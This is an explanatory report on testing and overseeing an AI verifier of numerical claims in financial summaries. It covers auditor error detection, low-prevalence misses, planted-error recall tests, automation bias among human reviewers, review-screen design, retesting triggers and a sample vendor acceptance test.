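An audit's accuracy depends on how well the auditor finds errors. He and colleagues also tested human readers on financial documents with planted errors. The readers found 61% of general errors, such as impossible dates, 45% of errors in financial terms and rules, and 44% of errors that required reasoning across the document. These percentages are consistent with readers finding 48 of 96 errors overall. About 84% of the passages they marked were real errors, so they missed far more errors than they falsely flagged. Most of the benchmark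 is in Chinese, and readers had to find inconsistencies within a document, so an auditor who has both a claim and its source should do better.

Errors are harder to catch when they are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 29 publications on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in a baggage scan, in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. They cite miss rates that rose from 10% to 30–40% only because targets became rarer. In one experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

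Caruso and colleagues found that when targets were rare, people became less willing to say that one was present, but not significantly worse at telling targets from other items. Professionals showed no significant advantage over novices. The average shift may be exaggerated, since smaller studies reported larger effects. Checking figures is also different from searching images. Still, an auditor looking for three errors in 1,000 claims faces a lower target rate than most of these experiments used.

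Planting errors in the auditor's sample can help the auditor catch real ones. Airport security systems insert fictitious weapons into real baggage scans and notify screeners when they have spotted one. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method with students searching for letters. In one experiment with 32 participants, adding planted targets with feedback raised detection of the real ones from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant increase in false alarms. In another experiment with two kinds of target, planting only one kind did not improve detection of the other. A firm that plants only changed digits should therefore not expect its auditors to get better at noticing wrong periods.

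The evidence for planting cases is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier version of the method, which used bursts of frequent targets, also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over double screening, so a second reader may work just as well where a firm can afford one.

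Planted errors can also measure what share of errors the auditor catches. If a firm mixes 50 into the 1,000 passed claims and the auditor finds 40, the auditor's recall is about 80%. Finding three real errors would then suggest that the sample contains about 3.75. The firm must plant errors only in copies, so that none can reach a client.

### How much reviewers trust the verifier

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of omission, when people overlook a problem that the system did not flag, from errors of commission, when they follow its wrong advice. An analyst using a number checker makes an error of omission by trusting a wrong figure because the checker passed it, and an error of commission by, for example, changing a correct figure because the checker flagged it.

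Wrong advice can have a large effect even on experts. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. Wrong suggestions cut inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers held up better, but their share still dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%.

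Other studies found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts first estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample and then saw an AI estimate. They abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of their decisions, and US military cadets did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

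These percentages are not directly comparable, partly because the 560 medical assessments include those where the AI was right. The medical rate may also be lower because people made their decisions before seeing the AI's recommendation, which reduces reliance on it, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. The cadet study measured only errors of commission, but errors of omission are probably the greater danger with a number checker. In a related point about accounting firms, Farrell (2026) argues in *Your firm's review process runs on a signal AI doesn't send* that AI output looks excellent everywhere, which makes it harder to find the parts that need scrutiny.

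### What to show the reviewer

In the FinGround pilot, analysts strongly preferred citations that pointed to a table cell, such as "Table 3, Row: Operating Income, Col: FY2024", over citations that pointed to a paragraph. Cell citations let them check a claim in seconds instead of minutes. They most valued explanations that showed the two conflicting values side by side. In a survey afterwards, 20 of the 24 analysts rated the system at least 4 out of 5 for practical acceptability.

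Research on automation bias supports this design. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can make people rely on AI more, but reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Reviewers should therefore be able to open the source with one click and correct the verdict with another.

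A useful screen would show:

- the claim within its original sentence, with the checked figure highlighted
- the source cell with its row, column, unit and period
- the claimed value beside the source value, or the full calculation for a derived figure
- whether the evidence contradicts the claim or the search found none
- both values and their filing dates, if the company restated the figure

For headline figures, the screen could hide the model's verdict until the reviewer has compared the claim with the source. This takes longer, so it is probably not suitable for every claim. Passed claims should link to their source cells, since a tick alone discourages people from checking the source.

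Guo and colleagues found no sign of growing alert fatigue in the pilot. Analysts overrode between 5.8% and 6.3% of the system's decisions each week, with no significant trend. But a steady rate could also come from reviewers who accept most flags without reading them. A firm can test this by adding a few false flags to the queue and counting how many the reviewers reject.

### When to test again

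A test result applies to one combination of summariser, verifier and documents. The firm should repeat the planted-error test when any of these change:

| Change | Reason to retest |
|---|---|
| New summarising model | It makes different errors and words them differently. Guo and colleagues' verifier caught fewer errors in text by models other than GPT-4o |
| New document type | Tables, units and headings differ, so the search may fail even if the verifier works |
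| New filing season | Companies restate figures, change their segments and adopt new tags |
| New verifier version, prompt or threshold | A model with better general scores can still raise more false alarms or miss more errors |

In the pilot, the reported miss rate on 12 filings from 2024, later than any training data, was 4.1%, close to the overall 3.8%. This is only slightly reassuring about new filings, because 4.1% represents about eight misses if queries were spread evenly across filings.

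To compare two versions of a verifier, the firm should run both on the same planted errors and count the errors that only one version catches. Suppose the new version catches 12 errors that the old one misses, and misses 4 that the old one catches. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of improvement. The firm should also add new errors to each test and keep them from the developer, who might otherwise train the verifier on them.

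Between tests, a firm can watch for sudden changes in support scores or in how often reviewers override the verifier, as Guo and colleagues plan to do. Such changes can be an early sign of a problem, but recall may change even when both measures stay steady.

### An acceptance test

A buyer could ask for the following test before signing a contract. Its pass marks suit client reports, and the buyer could relax them for internal drafts.

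1. The vendor fixes the model version, prompt and threshold, and agrees to return a support score for every claim.
2. The buyer selects at least 50 recent summaries by its own model, based on filings that the vendor has not seen.
3. The buyer plants 300 errors in copies of these summaries, with 60 in each of five groups: values within 5% of the truth, wrong periods, wrong line items or entities, wrong calculations, and figures with no basis in the source. A second person confirms that each claim is unsupported and that its rounding looks natural.
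4. The buyer adds 400 claims that a person has confirmed as correct, including rounded, hedged and restated figures.
5. The vendor's whole system runs on the summaries, including the splitting and search steps. An abstention counts as a flag, and a claim that the splitter drops counts as a pass.
6. The verifier passes if it misses at most 8 of the 300 errors and at most 1 in any group. This supports a miss rate under 5% for the whole mix and under 10% for each group, each with 95% confidence.
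7. The buyer sets a limit on false alarms that its reviewers can handle. If the verifier flags 20 of the 400 correct claims, its false-alarm rate is 5%, with an interval of about 3% to 8%.
8. During the first month of use, the buyer audits 1,000 randomly chosen passed claims, with 50 planted errors mixed in to measure the auditors. The vendor gives notice of every later version, and the buyer repeats steps 3 to 7.

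Current small verifiers would probably fail step 6. Guo and colleagues report 71.4% recall for values within 5% of the truth, and at that rate their verifier would miss about 17 of the 60 errors in that group. A buyer could still use it if fixed rules or a person checked those figures. Guo and colleagues call for people to verify every numerical claim when small errors could have material consequences.
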